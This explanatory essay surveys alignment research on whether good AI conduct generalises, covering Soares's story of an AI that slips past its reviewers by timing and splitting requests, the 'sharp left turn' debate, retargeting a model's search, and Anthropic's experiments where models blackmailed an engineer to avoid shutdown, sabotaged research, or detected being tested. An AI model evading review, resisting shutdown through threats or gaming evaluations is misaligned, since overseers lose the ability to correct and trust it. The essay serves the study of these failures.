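Another part of the AI detects that the work has stalled and tries a method that has helped before. It translates the problem into an abstract diagram of the kind it uses for strategy games and computer networks, and searches it for a solution. Some points in the diagram represent the reviewers, and some of the numbers represent how carefully each one checks. The search finds that long instructions get through if the AI waits for a certain weekday and sends about a dozen small requests first. The AI has now found a way around its reviewers, and its training didn't prevent this because the training had targeted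 only direct thoughts about deception.

Each method in the story is useful and harmless on its own. For example, Pólya advised looking at a simplified version of a problem, which Wentworth calls relaxation. But the plan is a one-off solution made of these reusable methods, so neither testing the methods separately nor reading the AI's earlier plans would have revealed it.

Soares thinks developers could train an AI to avoid obvious deception without making it much less useful, but that training it not to combine its methods in new ways would destroy the ability they wanted. He thinks the problem lies in the world rather than in the AI, because avoiding review really would help the AI finish its task, and a general problem solver is good at finding what helps.

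He calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect a real AI to think this way. But he claims that any set of methods flexible enough for hard problems will also combine in ways its developers didn't intend. He sees two possible solutions. Developers could build an AI whose goals would not benefit from deception, or they could ensure that it never combines its methods to deceive, which would require understanding its thinking very well.

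Soares made a broader prediction a year earlier, in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that AI systems will at some point start working well far outside the situations they trained in, as humans do and chimpanzees don't, and that their alignment won't carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". In a later post, he adds that the turn would probably break many of a system's earlier safety properties.

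One reason to expect this difference is that mistakes about facts tend to cause failures that reveal them, as when a bridge falls down because its engineer was wrong about the strength of steel. A plan that serves the wrong goal can succeed completely, so there may be no failure to reveal the mistake.

### Replies to Soares

Perhaps the best reply came from a reader of *Deep Deceptiveness*, who pointed out that the AI in the story uses all its ingenuity on the experiments and none on being honest. If it pursued honesty as strongly as results, it would use the same general methods for both. It would look for ways its plan might mislead the reviewers, find the weekday trick and drop it. General problem solving would then help good conduct carry over to new situations as well.

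This depends on whether training can produce such a desire, and the reader was unsure. Most people enjoy ice cream, but some embrace their liking for it while others treat it as an urge to resist. An AI might view its trained honesty in either of these ways. Someone else worried that an AI with firm ideas of its own about being helpful might refuse correction.

Another reader suggested checking every plan for deception from several angles, including after the AI has translated it into another form. This might work in Soares's example, because the solution in the diagram eventually has to become real instructions. But the check would have to detect that sending a few small requests before a large one was a way to avoid review.

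Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers mostly want to train an AI to report its thinking faithfully, which goes further than penalising deception. Soares expects this training won't carry over either. Xu also asked why the AI would use something as exotic as a diagram before trying something more mundane, and Soares agreed this was a fair question. The question matters because developers are more likely to catch mundane evasions in ordinary tests.

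The wider disagreement is about whether abilities or good conduct generalise further. Steven Byrnes sets out both sides in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Optimists say that an AI with a robust motivation to be helpful can apply it in a wide variety of situations. Pessimists ask whether the AI has that motivation at all. Byrnes thinks the two sides differ partly in how much they expect AI to work without supervision, and he is mostly pessimistic.

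### Retargeting the search

If developers can't block every bad plan, they might try to change what the plans are for. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls his version of this idea "Just Retarget the Search". It relies on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and has three steps:

1. Find the model's own concept of the aim people want it to have, such as doing what the user intends.
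2. Find the general-purpose search process that makes its plans.
3. Rewire the model so that this process always takes that concept as its goal.

The search process also calls itself on smaller problems, so developers should replace only the outermost goal. If they set the goal of every call, the model could no longer plan the intermediate steps.

Success would solve the inner alignment problem, which is to make a model pursue the goal its developers chose and not another that happened to fit its training. Developers would still have to decide what that goal should be. Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. He expects developers would need to repeat it during training, while the search is still forming. He also thinks a model is more likely to have a usable concept of "user intention" than of "human values".

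The proposal works only if the model has a search process that takes its goal as a separate input and does most of the planning. Shah expects search to play only a minor role. The method also wouldn't suit a system like NARS, which works on many goals at once and keeps changing their priorities, because it has no single outermost goal to replace.

The model's heuristics must also work for the new goal. One participant gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised knowledge of which positions lead to a win. If someone gave it a goal about its number of pawns instead, the search would still run, but most of that knowledge would be useless. A retargeted AI could similarly be much less capable than one that kept its original goal. Another participant answered that a system that couldn't adapt to new goals wouldn't be a general intelligence, and that some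 loss of efficiency may not matter if all the leading systems are retargeted in the same way.

Finally, the model must have a concept that matches the aim closely enough, and must keep it. If Benson-Tilsen is right that a powerful mind keeps creating new ideas as it works, the concept may change after developers connect the search to it.

The ARC-AGI-3 tests show that developers could find and edit one of an AI system's searches without redirecting the system itself. Astra wrote some of its search routines as ordinary programs. Anyone could open such a file and change its goal, but Astra could then write another. To redirect Astra, developers would have to find whatever in the model's weights led it to write the program.

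Interpretability researchers can't yet explain models completely, and two leading teams have moved away from trying. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards safety work that can be useful within 18 months. Anthropic now uses tools that translate its models' internal activity into text to help with monitoring, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

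Such partial tools are of little use for retargeting, as Shah pointed out in the original discussion, but they can help with other methods. For instance, if two AIs debate in front of a human judge, one might use them to show that the other is thinking about how to make a pathogen, even if nobody understands the rest of its thinking.

Better tools are also becoming more urgent. The simplest way to see how a model reached a new solution is to read its written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could.

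### Training on actions and training on reasons

Developers can find out whether a model's good conduct carries over by training it on one kind of situation and testing it on another, even if they don't understand the model's structure. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after the company found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas.

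In one test, an AI agent read a company's emails and learned that an engineer was about to shut the agent down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Two other tests gave the AI a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Across the three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly 22% of the time.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI did nothing wrong. In another version, the AI also explained its ethical reasons. They produced these explanations by telling Claude to think carefully about honesty and human oversight, then removed that instruction before training.

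In a third set, a person, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked the AI for advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Added training | Tokens | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
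| Similar dilemmas, good actions with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

So training on advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the test, although in the advice training the model only talked to people and took no actions. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit, which covers a broader range of bad behaviour. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment on audits of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can keep a problem from showing up on the test without solving it.

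In the last row of the table, advice that Claude hadn't rewritten barely helped, so the change of setting can't explain the result. The quality of the reasoning probably explains it, although the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too. Detailed questions about examples helped Catrambone and Holyoak's students in a similar way.

Teaching principles directly also helped. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

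Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that principles affect what a model learns from examples. They trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave them all the same training in how to behave. The models could still end up with different values. This suggests that the same good actions can come from several motives, which is what pessimists in the sharp left turn debate fear.

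### How far good conduct has carried

A low score on these tests can also mean that the model detects that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on cases like the blackmail scenario, scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment. But Nanda and colleagues recount that its score rose to about 8% when researchers weakened its internal signal that it was being tested. The models that Kutasov and colleagues used for most of their experiments had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it can't have been in that training data, but the models could still have detected that the scenario looked staged.

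In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts, both from Anthropic, are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some carefully chosen training carries over to some very different situations, while Lindsey described what often happens. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published four case studies of leading models from several companies still behaving badly, for example by sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

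The evidence about specific failures is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents worked on one failure at a time, so this is closer to evidence of near transfer than to evidence that a model trained not to flatter people will also refuse to sabotage their work.

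The most important kind of transfer is from situations where an AI has no chance of escaping human control to situations where it could succeed. This is also the hardest kind to test, because developers can't safely give a powerful AI a real chance to escape just to see what it does. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, argues that an AI's good conduct must hold even when it could escape, and he would begin by making sure that it follows instructions when it can't. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests including decisions about whether to evade human control in training, but warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a very intelligent system.
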